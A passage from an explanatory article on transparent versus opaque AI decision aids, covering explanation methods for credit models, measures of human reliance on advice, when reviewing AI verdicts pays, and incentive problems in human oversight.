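# Transparent and opaque AI assistance: whether people can tell them apart and when AI advice should be checked

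## What transparent and opaque assistance are, and how reliance is measured

An AI adviser reads a case, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and gives a recommendation to a person, who then decides. Such systems have entered lending, medicine and criminal justice, largely because institutions want a human to keep the final say. Their designers choose how much of the system's working to show. *Black-box assistance* is a bare recommendation, prediction or mark. *White-box assistance* is advice that comes with information about how the system produced it. Its supporters hope that people who see reasons will know when to accept the advice and when to give the case a *review*, meaning a separate examination before the advice takes effect. Whether experiments find this depends heavily on what participants saw on the screen and how the experimenters measured reliance.

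### One loan application, four displays

In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) compare ways of explaining a credit model. They use the case of a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car. The model classifies her as a good credit risk.

A loan officer with black-box assistance sees only that verdict. The officer can agree or disagree with it, but can't see the reasoning and so can't dispute a particular step. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a model may be a black box either because its calculations are too complicated for a person to understand or because its owner keeps them secret. The effect on the officer is the same in both cases, so even a simple formula counts as black-box assistance if the officer sees only its verdict.

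An *interpretable model* is one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built one from about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. The model assigns risk points for each of 23 features. One feature is an outside agency's risk estimate, where a higher number means lower risk. The model adds points for falling below each of four thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81), plus a fixed −1.094 for having an estimate on file. An applicant with an estimate of 33 falls below all four and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points. An applicant with 85 gets only the −1.094. The model totals the points within groups of related features, converts each total into a sub-score and combines the sub-scores into one overall risk.

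An officer with this display can redo the sum and work out what would have changed the result. The display doesn't show whether the formula is any good, including whether 64 is a sensible threshold or whether past borrowers resemble the current applicant.

Partial disclosure is common too. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, publishes the weights of its five categories, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. It keeps the exact calculation proprietary, so borrowers can learn which categories matter most but cannot compute their scores.

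When the model is too complex to read, designers often add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. The commonest kind is *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of the input counted towards the output. (For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the influential regions.) For the young borrower, the attribution method SHAP gives these scores, where a positive number pushes towards "bad risk":

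| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Amount requested (3,632 euros) | +0.13 |
| Age (22) | −0.12 |
| Housing (rents) | −0.04 |
| Purpose (car) | −0.03 |
| Sex (female) | −0.03 |

SHAP scores add up. As *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-assessment system, sets out, the model's output equals a base value plus the contributions of all the features:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) includes a simple example of the sum for a refused applicant. The average score for "good credit" was 0.7, and this applicant's features lowered it by 0.38 to 0.32, below the "bad credit" score of 0.68.

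From the attributions, the officer can learn things the verdict alone didn't show, such as that the model uses the applicant's sex. But they describe only the model. The fact that being 22 counted in the borrower's favour is not evidence that young people repay their loans. The scores also don't show how the result would change if the applicant's details were different. In an invented example from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), an applicant's income of $28,000 contributes −0.25 to a refusal, and the applicant asks what a higher income would have done. The −0.25 isn't enough to work that out, because it applies only to the applicant's actual details, and the effect of income may differ at higher incomes.

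Attribution methods can also disagree with one another. LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour near the case. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, ran both methods on the same credit model. The two lists of the ten most important features overlapped by 80%, but the agreement in their order was weak enough to be due to chance (a rank correlation of 0.43). If an officer reads that income was "the most important factor", that ranking may partly reflect the choice of method.

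Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a black box is a poor substitute for using a model that people can read. A perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, she reasons, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, cite real messages from credit agencies, in which the same customer can be praised for low credit usage and warned about having too few accounts, with no way to see how the two trade off. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an approximation can still be useful. They argue that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement.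 Both sides accept that a post-hoc explanation is separate from the calculation it describes and can differ from it.

The last display is a *written rationale*, a justification in ordinary language, usually from a language model. Cedro and Martens's version for the young borrower begins with the loan amount, which pushes towards bad risk, then gives her age as the strongest factor in the other direction, and presents the smaller factors as deciding the outcome. This is far easier to read than a column of signed decimals, but without the numbers the reader can't see that the amount and the age nearly cancel out.

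A rationale does not necessarily describe how the system computed its advice. Even when the model that writes it receives the attributions, the rationale can misstate them. Pratama and Tseng gave the top four factors to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and audited one of its rationales. The rationale presented three of the four factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. One case from a weak model is not enough to estimate an error rate for today's systems, but it shows that readers who never see the attributions may be unable to tell whether a fluent rationale is faithful.

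### How a system works and how often it is right

None of these displays shows the officer how accurate the system is. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, sort what an AI adviser can offer into the prediction, information about that prediction (such as attributions, rationales or the model's confidence) and information about the model as a whole (such as its accuracy, or the complete rules of a simple model). This grouping suits a catalogue of designs, but it puts accuracy figures, which show how often a system is right, in the same category as readable formulas, which show how it reaches a verdict. If a lender printed "right 75% of the time" under every unexplained verdict, the officer would know how often to expect errors but not how the system reached any verdict. An officer could also read an entire scoring formula without learning that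 it is wrong in four cases out of ten. A confidence figure for a single case is also information about reliability, since it doesn't show how the system reached its verdict.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) match the two kinds of information to different human errors. People who misjudge how often the system is right may need its accuracy on past cases. People who judge its overall accuracy correctly but follow it in the wrong cases may need a better display of the individual case, or a stronger reason to study it. So if an experiment gives one group both an explanation and an accuracy figure, and the other group neither, it cannot show which of the two caused any difference between the groups.

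### Two meanings of "telling apart"

The question of whether people can tell transparent from opaque assistance also combines two separate abilities. *Recognising transparency* is seeing whether a system really shows its working, rather than nothing or something uninformative. *Discrimination* is telling correct advice from incorrect advice, case by case.

A person can recognise transparency without being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and vice versa. Suppose an officer understands the points formula perfectly and knows that it is the whole model. The officer has recognised transparency, but may still be unable to say which of today's approvals will default, because the formula omits whatever makes them default. A colleague who sees only the verdicts, but has noticed over the years that the system misjudges seasonal workers, discriminates well without seeing how the system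 works. Hatherley and colleagues attribute the underlying point to critics of post-hoc explanation, who argue that an account of how a model reached an output does not show that the output is true. Success at one task is therefore no evidence of success at the other, so experiments have to test them separately.

### Counting what people do with advice

Asking people whether they trust a system doesn't measure either ability. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. A person may distrust a system but have to use it, or think highly of one mainly because it tends to agree with them.

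Reliance has four possible outcomes, since the advice is right or wrong and the person follows or overrides it. Let *a* be the share of right advice that a person follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice that they follow.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance (*a*) | Under-reliance (1 − *a*) |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance (*b*) | Appropriate reliance (1 − *b*) |

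Many studies report figures that ignore the rows of this table. *Adherence* is how often a person follows the advice, right or wrong. The *switch fraction* narrows this to cases where the person first gave a different answer, and counts how often they changed it to match the system's. If an officer initially disagrees with 40 verdicts and gives way on 24, the switch fraction is 0.6. For numerical judgements researchers use the *weight of advice*, the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

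weight of advice = |final − initial| ÷ |advice − initial|

A loan officer who puts the risk of default at 30%, reads the system's estimate of 10% and settles on 20% has a weight of advice of 0.5. All of these figures measure the advice's influence, which by itself is a poor guide to the quality of the decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a system is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, the final decisions could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct, depending on which third they override.

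Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint tone in noise, separates the ability to discriminate from the inclination to say yes. Each piece of advice gives the person some impression of soundness. Right advice tends to leave a stronger impression than wrong advice, the two sets of impressions overlap, and the person accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two sets, in standard deviations. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, a d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell them apart. The bias measure c locates the threshold. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply both to AI advice, treating acceptance of right advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false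 alarm:

d′ = z(*a*) − z(*b*)

c = −½ [z(*a*) + z(*b*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 0.84. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. Some papers reverse the sign, including *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the correction of an error as the hit. It describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It also addresses tests with only a few errors, where a person may catch all or none of them. Their rate is then 1 or 0, for which z is infinite, and the usual fix is to add half a case to each count.

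A subtler problem is that people have opinions of their own, so their answers can match the advice even when they don't use it. Suppose an officer never looks at the advice, is right 70% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the system's. In a yes-or-no task, this officer's answers will match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. That makes *a* 0.7, *b* 0.3 and d′ about 1.05, which is a respectable score even though the officer ignored the system.

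To avoid this, researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and then count only the cases where the two disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the system already agree. Berger and colleagues restrict their hit and false-alarm rates in the same way, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer. One drawback is that this method discards cases where the person and the system make the same mistake, which need review even though nothing prompts anyone to check them. Committing to an answer first can also change how people treat the advice, and many working systems show the advice and the case together.

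Guo and colleagues divide a person's losses into two kinds. Suppose an officer disagrees with the system on 100 yes-or-no cases and the system is right in 60 of them. An ideal reader could tell from the files which 60, and so would get all 100 right. The officer sides with the system 80 times, 50 rightly and 30 wrongly, and ends with 60 correct decisions, the same as if they had always sided with it. Someone who also sided with it 80 times, but chose the best 80, would have got 80 right. The officer has lost 20 cases by following the system too often (reliance loss) and another 20 by following it on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss).

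The information in real case files rarely lets people decide every case correctly, and when it doesn't, using the four-outcome table means judging their decisions with hindsight. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) give the example of someone who takes an umbrella after a sensible reading of the forecast, which is a sound decision even if it doesn't rain. They argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the experiment gave those people enough information to work out the best choice. They found that 10 of 39 studies drawing such conclusions had done so. Many published claims of over-reliance therefore show that people followed wrong advice, but not that they should have known better.

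Advice from language models can also be hard to fit into the table. It can be partly correct or concern matters with no agreed answer, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. One workaround for partly correct advice is to score a text statement by statement, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* does, counting both the errors a person corrects and the true statements they spoil.

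### Why one score is not enough

It is tempting to fold everything into a single number. If *p* is the system's accuracy, the share of cases in which a person relies appropriately is

appropriate reliance = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

In a yes-or-no task, this equals the accuracy of the final decisions, because overriding a wrong answer leaves only the right one. The table below shows the result for five imaginary officers whose system is right 75% of the time. Both *a* and *b* are counted over all the advice.

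| Officer | *a* | *b* | Score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80% of all advice | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Follows 90% of all advice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | −1.28 |
| Follows everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | undefined | undefined |
| Discriminates, fairly trusting | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Discriminates better, more cautious | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.725 | 1.37 | +0.16 |

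The officer who follows 90% of the advice scores 0.70 and the one who follows 80% scores 0.65, though neither distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice. When *a* equals *b*, the score is (1 − *p*) plus (2*p* − 1) times the rate of following, so following more advice raises it whenever the system is right more than half the time. An explanation that only made people more compliant would then count as improving appropriate reliance. The officer with the highest measured d′ also scores lower than the one who approves everything without reading it.

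The rankings also depend on the system's accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the fairly trusting officer, with *a* and *b* unchanged, scores 0.79, while the one who follows everything scores 0.95. At 60%, the order reverses, with scores of 0.72 and 0.60. These projections are rough because people may well change their habits when a system gets better or worse, but anyone who knows *a* and *b* can make them. A study has to report *a* and *b* separately because a published score of 0.75 fits both officers equally well and can't be used to make these projections.

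## When checking pays, and what an explanation can add

Most of a good system's advice is right, so a loan officer who checks every case spends most of that time confirming correct advice. A simple expected-value calculation shows when checking is worth the time.

### The review rule

Let *p* be the chance that the advice on a case is wrong. A review corrects wrong advice with probability *r* and so avoids a loss *L*, which makes its expected benefit *p*·*r*·*L*. Reviewers can also do damage. With probability 1 − *p* the advice was right, and if the officer then overturns it with probability *f*, at a loss of *M*, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M*. The review itself costs *c*. The officer should therefore review the case when

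*p*·*r*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M* > *c*

In yes-or-no decisions, *r* and *f* are the 1 − *b* and 1 − *a* of the four-outcome table, counted over the reviewed cases.

Suppose that 5% of a system's verdicts are wrong, a review catches 60% of the errors, each error costs the lender 1,000 euros, a review costs 20 euros, and officers never overturn a correct verdict. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 euros, so reviewing every case saves a net 10 euros per case. The break-even error rate is *c*/(*r*·*L*) = 20/600, or about 3.3%.

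An explanation can help the officer choose which cases to review. In this example, the explanation looks odd in a fifth of cases, and 17% of those verdicts are wrong. It looks normal in the rest, where 2% are wrong, so the overall error rate is still 5%. Reviewing an odd-looking case gains 0.17 × 600 − 20 = 82 euros, while reviewing a normal-looking one loses 8. An officer who reviews only the odd-looking cases gains an average of 0.2 × 82 = 16.4 euros per case. That is 6.4 euros more than reviewing every case, minus the value of the time spent reading explanations. That time can use up the whole gain, because the officer has to read every explanation to find the odd ones.

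If the explanation doesn't help separate wrong verdicts from right ones, odd-looking and normal-looking verdicts are both wrong 5% of the time, and the explanation doesn't help the officer choose which cases to review. It can even do harm, because an officer who wrongly believes it helps will review only the odd-looking fifth and gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 euros per case, instead of the 10 from reviewing everything.

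People can also sort advice without an explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a person who knows that a system's yes answers are rarely wrong, and who therefore accepts every yes and checks every no. If the lender's system refuses a fifth of applicants, and 17% of its refusals and 2% of its approvals are wrong, the officer can gain the full 16.4 euros using the verdicts alone. An explanation is worth showing only if it separates right from wrong advice better than the verdict, the size of the loan and the officer's experience already do.

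An explanation that doesn't help sort cases may still improve the reviews. If it halves the cost of a review to 10 euros, reviewing everything gains 20 euros per case, more than the sorting explanation does. Raising *r* from 60% to 80% instead gives the same gain.

The error rate alone is also a poor guide to which cases to review. A loan with a 1% chance of error and 10,000 euros at stake is worth a 20-euro review (0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 60 euros), while one with a 10% chance of error and 200 euros at stake is not (0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = 12 euros). A verdict may also be likely to be wrong for reasons that no reviewer could find in the file. If *r* is only 10%, even the odd-looking cases, with their 17% error rate, aren't worth reviewing at 20 euros each.

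### When reviewers spoil right advice

The example assumed that *f* was zero. Suppose instead that officers overturn 2% of the correct verdicts they review, and that each such mistake also costs 1,000 euros.

| Cases reviewed | Gain per case if *f* = 0 | Gain per case if *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0 | −9.0 |
| Odd-looking fifth only | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Reviewing everything now loses money. An *f* of just over 1% is enough to wipe out the gain, because there are nineteen right verdicts that review could spoil for every wrong one it could correct. The break-even error rate rises from 3.3% to (*c* + *f*·*M*)/(*r*·*L* + *f*·*M*) = 40/620, or about 6.5%. For the normal-looking cases, review would lose money even if it were free, since it would recover 12 euros per case and lose 19.6.

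Good sorting is worth more with *f* at 2% than at zero. Its gain over the best simple policy rises from 6.4 euros, when that policy was to review everything, to 13.1 euros, now that it is to review nothing. But an explanation can also affect *f*. If a feature attribution makes a sound verdict look strange, the officer has a new reason to overturn it.

### An explanation as evidence about the machine

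The rule treats the effort and quality of a review as fixed, but people decide how hard to look, and what they have already seen affects that decision. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, presents a mathematical model of this choice.

In the model, a machine advises a person on a yes-or-no question. A good machine is always right, and a bad one is right half the time. The person knows the probability θ that the machine is good, but not whether it is. The machine's advice comes with an explanation that looks either sound or poor, and this appearance matches the machine's quality with probability ξ. The explanation gives no information about the machine's quality when ξ = 0.5 and shows it with certainty when ξ = 1.

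The person combines the advice and the explanation by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and then decides how much to study the case. Study costs λ for each unit of uncertainty that it removes, so a high λ stands for a hard case or a tired person. Someone who weighs the value of a right answer (set at 1) against this cost will study until they reach a fixed level of certainty:

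target certainty = e^(1/λ) ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ))

If the advice and explanation already take them past the target, they accept the advice without any study.

If yes and no are equally likely and half of all machines are good, bare advice is right 75% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the target is 88%, so a person who sees the advice starts out 75% sure and studies until they are 88% sure. A person with no machine would also stop at 88%, so in this model bare advice saves effort but prevents no errors.

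With an explanation, the person's confidence in the advice becomes (1 + ξ)/2 if the explanation looks sound and 1 − ξ/2 if it looks poor. At ξ = 0.7 those figures are 85% and 65%, both below 88%, so the person studies to the same target as before and is right just as often. At ξ = 0.9 they are 95% and 55%. The person now accepts the advice straight away when the explanation looks sound, and is right 95% of the time in those cases, but has to study almost from scratch when it looks poor.

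The table gives the formulas' results for this case and for a harder one with λ = 0.8. The percentages are shares of all cases, and effort is set at 100 for bare advice at each level of difficulty.

| Case | Explanation | Final accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | None | 88.1% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 100 |
| Easier | ξ = 0.7 | 88.1% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 86 |
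| Easier | ξ = 0.9 | 91.5% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 82 |
| Harder | None | 77.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 100 |
| Harder | ξ = 0.7 | 81.4% | 16.1% | 2.6% | 183 |
| Harder | ξ = 0.9 | 86.4% | 9.1% | 4.6% | 246 |

Boyacı and colleagues prove that these patterns are general. Weak explanations save effort but don't change accuracy or reliance. Strong ones raise accuracy by reducing over-reliance, but they also increase under-reliance. They make the most difference on complex tasks and for people with little attention to spare, though they can also add to those people's workload. In the harder case above, someone who gets advice without an explanation is nearly sure enough to stop checking, while someone who sees a poor explanation still has most of the checking to do.

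How far this carries over to real explanations depends mainly on ξ. The "explanation" in the model is a signal about whether the machine is good, so a green or red light that was right equally often would have the same effect. The model therefore shows what would follow if explanations revealed bad advice, but not whether a list of feature attributions does so. It also assumes that people know ξ. An officer who assumes every fluent rationale is sound will be far more confident than the evidence allows and will stop studying too early.

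In the basic model, reading an explanation takes no effort. In an extension where it does, people ignore explanations that are too laborious. Boyacı and colleagues illustrate this with a maze, where a highlighted route is much easier to follow than the same route written out as a string of lefts, rights, ups and downs. In another extension, explainable machines are less accurate, and the benefit of explanations shrinks as the loss of accuracy grows, eventually to nothing.

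The yes-or-no set-up is another limit. In it, advice can make people put in less effort but never makes their decisions worse on average. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that this holds for every problem with two possible states of the world but can fail with three. In its example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps mild cases and harms patients with a contraindication. Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip the tests, which saves effort but leads to worse treatment on average.

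### Explanations that make the answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld take a stricter view, arguing that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Whether it faithfully describes the model's calculation hardly matters for a single decision. In the review rule, an explanation that helps people verify the answer lowers *c*, the cost of a review, and raises *r*, the success rate. If it brought *c* down to 2 euros and *r* up to 95%, reviewing everything would gain 0.05 × 950 − 2 = 45.5 euros per case, and nobody would need to choose which cases to review.

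Suppose, for example, that an AI says a maze has a way out and highlights a path. Without the path, a person could only trust the answer or solve the maze, but now they can check in seconds whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

Even in the maze example, checking the path can show that there is a way out, but not that there is none. If the path runs through a wall, the maze may still have a way out. A small change to the question can also make this kind of explanation useless. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a correct path to one of them doesn't answer it. The person would need to see the shortest path to each exit and compare the lengths.

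Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested the idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). In an experiment with 340 people, highlighted explanations made no difference to over-reliance when the mazes were easy, but reduced it when they were hard. Two more experiments, with 340 and 286 people, varied how hard the explanations were to follow, and over-reliance fell further when they were easier. This fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against the downsides of simply going along. An experiment using only easy tasks could therefore miss a real benefit.

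A forecast is much harder to check. Redoing the sum in the points formula confirms only the arithmetic, because whether the applicant will repay depends on future events, such as illness or redundancy, that are not in the file. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether an offender will reoffend. They also imagine two identical loan applications that receive identical advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation could have given the officer a reason to treat them differently.

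An explanation of a forecast can sometimes expose a mistake. Fok and Weld mention a cancer classifier that justifies its diagnosis by highlighting something outside the lung. In lending, the attributions might show that a refusal was mainly due to a very low income, and the officer might find from the payslip that someone had left out a digit. Officers can often check an input like this even when they can't check the forecast itself.

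They expect such cases to be rare, for two reasons. A model usually makes its mistakes for plausible reasons, so the explanation of a wrong answer tends to look fine. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who spots the bad reason may reject the correct answer, which raises *f*.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, including the maze, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. The remaining three showed a gain, but people did equally well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but five positive cases are few, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. The benchmark is also demanding, because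 an explanation can improve people's decisions without making the pair better than the AI alone.

The word "only" in their claim is probably too strong. People often know things that the AI does not, and an explanation can help them combine the two. *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* gives the example of forecasting how long an operation will take, where physicians often have contextual knowledge that the system lacks. A surgeon who learns of a complication needs to know whether the forecast already allows for it. The surgeon can't tell from the number alone but could from a list of the factors used, even though nobody can verify the length of an operation in advance.

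In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found experimental evidence of this kind of benefit. Explanations that complemented people's private information made their decisions more accurate, yet participants undervalued them. In his main experiment, people acted as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of default. Those whose bonuses depended on repayment sought out the predictions but avoided explanations that might show the AI penalising women or non-White borrowers. Those who saw such a penalty were more likely to override the profitable recommendation. Under the review rule, that override is a loss *M* if only money is measured, but a lender that cares about discrimination would not count it as one.

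### Why more reliable AI makes checking harder to pay for

The review rule also assumes that the person checking gains from it. In a bank, the officer does the checking, but the bank bears the losses. The bank cannot easily see how carefully an officer read a file, so it may have to pay for results instead. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that paying for results becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and *Wharton's When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it.

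The reason is visible in a simple version. Suppose that the bank pays a bonus *B* for every final decision that turns out to be right. An officer who approves everything unread earns it with probability 1 − *p*. A review raises that probability by *p*·*r*, so it is worth the officer's trouble only if *p*·*r*·*B* is at least *c*. The bonus must therefore be at least

*B* = *c* ÷ (*p*·*r*)

As *p* falls toward zero, *B* grows without limit. With the earlier figures of 5%, 60% and 20 euros, the bonus is 667 euros and the officer's expected pay is 653 euros per case, compared with 633 euros if the officer never opened a file.

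No bank would pay this on a small loan. The paradox matters where errors are expensive enough to make review worthwhile, so the next table uses a loss of 100,000 euros per error. It assumes that the bonus is the officer's only pay and that the bank cannot fine anyone. The totals combine pay with expected losses.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed | Bank's total cost per case with review | Without review |
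|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 667 | 2,653 | 5,000 |
| 3% | 1,111 | 2,298 | 3,000 |
| 2.4% | 1,389 | 2,336 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 3,333 | 3,720 | 1,000 |

At a 1% error rate, the bank gives up on review and accepts a loss of 1,000 euros per case. If it could trust officers to do the review for the 20 euros that covers their effort, the total would be 420 euros. As the error rate falls from 3% to 2.4%, the bank's total cost rises, so a rational manager could prefer a less reliable system. The increase is small in this example, and a large enough improvement in the AI still leaves the bank better off.

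Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to sustain any level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with a colleague, may slow this growth but cannot stop it. Spot checks on cases with known answers don't solve the problem either, because the AI will usually be right on those too.

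Their remedy is to plant cases in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong, and to pay only for catching those. Suppose the bank plants errors in 5% of files and pays 667 euros for each one caught. A careful officer expects 0.05 × 0.6 × 667 = 20 euros per case, just enough to cover the effort, and a careless one gets nothing. The expected payment no longer depends on the AI's real error rate. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors have to resemble natural ones. If officers learn to recognise the planted errors, they can catch those and accept the rest of the AI's advice without checking it.

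These models assume people work only for money, but many professionals would check carefully without a bonus. Still, a better system seems to reduce effort in practice. In an experiment that Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of differing quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert. *When Thinking Pays Off (2025)*, an experiment with 180 people, found that a pay scheme designed to counter over-reliance significantly reduced it.

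Wharton's summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to check. In the earlier example, if officers can identify the fifth of cases in which 17% of verdicts are wrong, and the bank pays bonuses only on those, the necessary bonus falls from 667 to 196 euros and the bank's average pay per case from 653 to about 37. Sorting can therefore save far more on incentives than the 6.4 euros it added to the value of the reviews themselves.

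### Letting the model's uncertainty choose the cases

Many models give a probability with each verdict, and a designer can use it to choose which cases to review without anyone reading an explanation. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the classic version of this method for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine gives no answer when its chance of error exceeds the cost of not answering divided by the cost of an error. This is the review rule with a perfect reviewer (*r* = 1 and *f* = 0). If a review costs 20 euros and an error costs 1,000 euros, an officer would review every verdict with less than 98% confidence. If the officer catches only 60% of errors, the cut-off drops to 96.7%.

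Chow's rule uses only the machine's chance of error, but handing over a hard case is pointless if the person would do no better. In a newer family of methods, called learning to defer, developers train the system on records of its own and people's answers, so that it passes on the cases where a person is more likely to be right.

Some evidence suggests that the system should make this choice. *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems* (Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Fügener and colleagues in which people and AI together outperformed either alone, but only when the AI decided which cases to delegate. When people decided, they misjudged what the AI could do.

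*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested several such designs in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, with help from the language model GPT-4o, which estimated the probability that each statement was true. When that probability was close to 0 or 1, participants were less accurate than if they had just followed it, which is the problem of spoiled right advice. They put less effort into those statements and gave too much weight to their own opinions. Human review of the AI's confident answers therefore lowered accuracy, even before counting the time and effort it took.

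The best design let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability made almost no difference, since people learn little from a figure near 50%. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best design would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The result applies to short factual claims and untrained participants, and people with knowledge that the model lacks could add more.

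All these methods depend on the model's probabilities being right. Agarwal and colleagues assume that they are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the statements the model rates as 90% likely to be true are true. When a model is confident but wrong, nobody checks the case. If a lender's model gives a 1% chance of error for verdicts that are actually wrong 10% of the time, no officer will review them, although each review would gain 0.10 × 600 − 20 = 40 euros on average.

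Calibration on average doesn't prevent this. Suppose 1% of the lender's most confident verdicts are wrong, exactly as the model's probabilities imply. If 5% of these verdicts concern seasonal workers, and 15% of those are wrong, the error rate for everyone else is about 0.26%. The seasonal workers' files are well worth reviewing, at a gain of 70 euros each, but the lender can't tell this from the model's confidence.

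An explanation could in principle reveal errors that the confidence figure misses. A scan with a 99% verdict and a highlight outside the lung should worry any radiologist. But if the system settles its confident cases automatically, no radiologist sees that highlight. One safeguard is to also review a random sample of the confident cases. Of 1,000 confident verdicts at the lender, about 50 would concern seasonal workers. Seven or eight of those would be wrong, compared with two or three of the other 950. Reviewing one in every 50 confident cases would cost 40 cents per case.

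## Whether people can recognise a transparent system

A loan officer who mistakes an uninformative explanation for a real one may review the wrong cases, so it matters whether people can recognise transparency.

An experimenter could easily test directly whether people recognise a transparent system. The experimenter would take one lending model and prepare three displays of its decisions: the points formula the model uses, an empty sentence such as "we assessed this application carefully", and a list of plausible factors that play no part in the calculation. Participants would see all three without labels and pick the one that shows how the model works. People who couldn't tell them apart would pick the formula a third of the time.

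Nobody seems to have published this full comparison. In the nearest experiments, researchers either hid the label but asked a slightly different question, or used empty and misleading displays but asked about trust instead of transparency.

### Tests that hide the label

*A Turing Test for Transparency* (2021) adapts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Participants read explanations and judged whether a person or a machine had produced them, and most couldn't tell. A person's reasons can't describe a model's calculation, so a participant who mistakes them for a machine's explanation has failed at a task close to recognising transparency. The tasks differ because a machine's explanation can also misdescribe the model.

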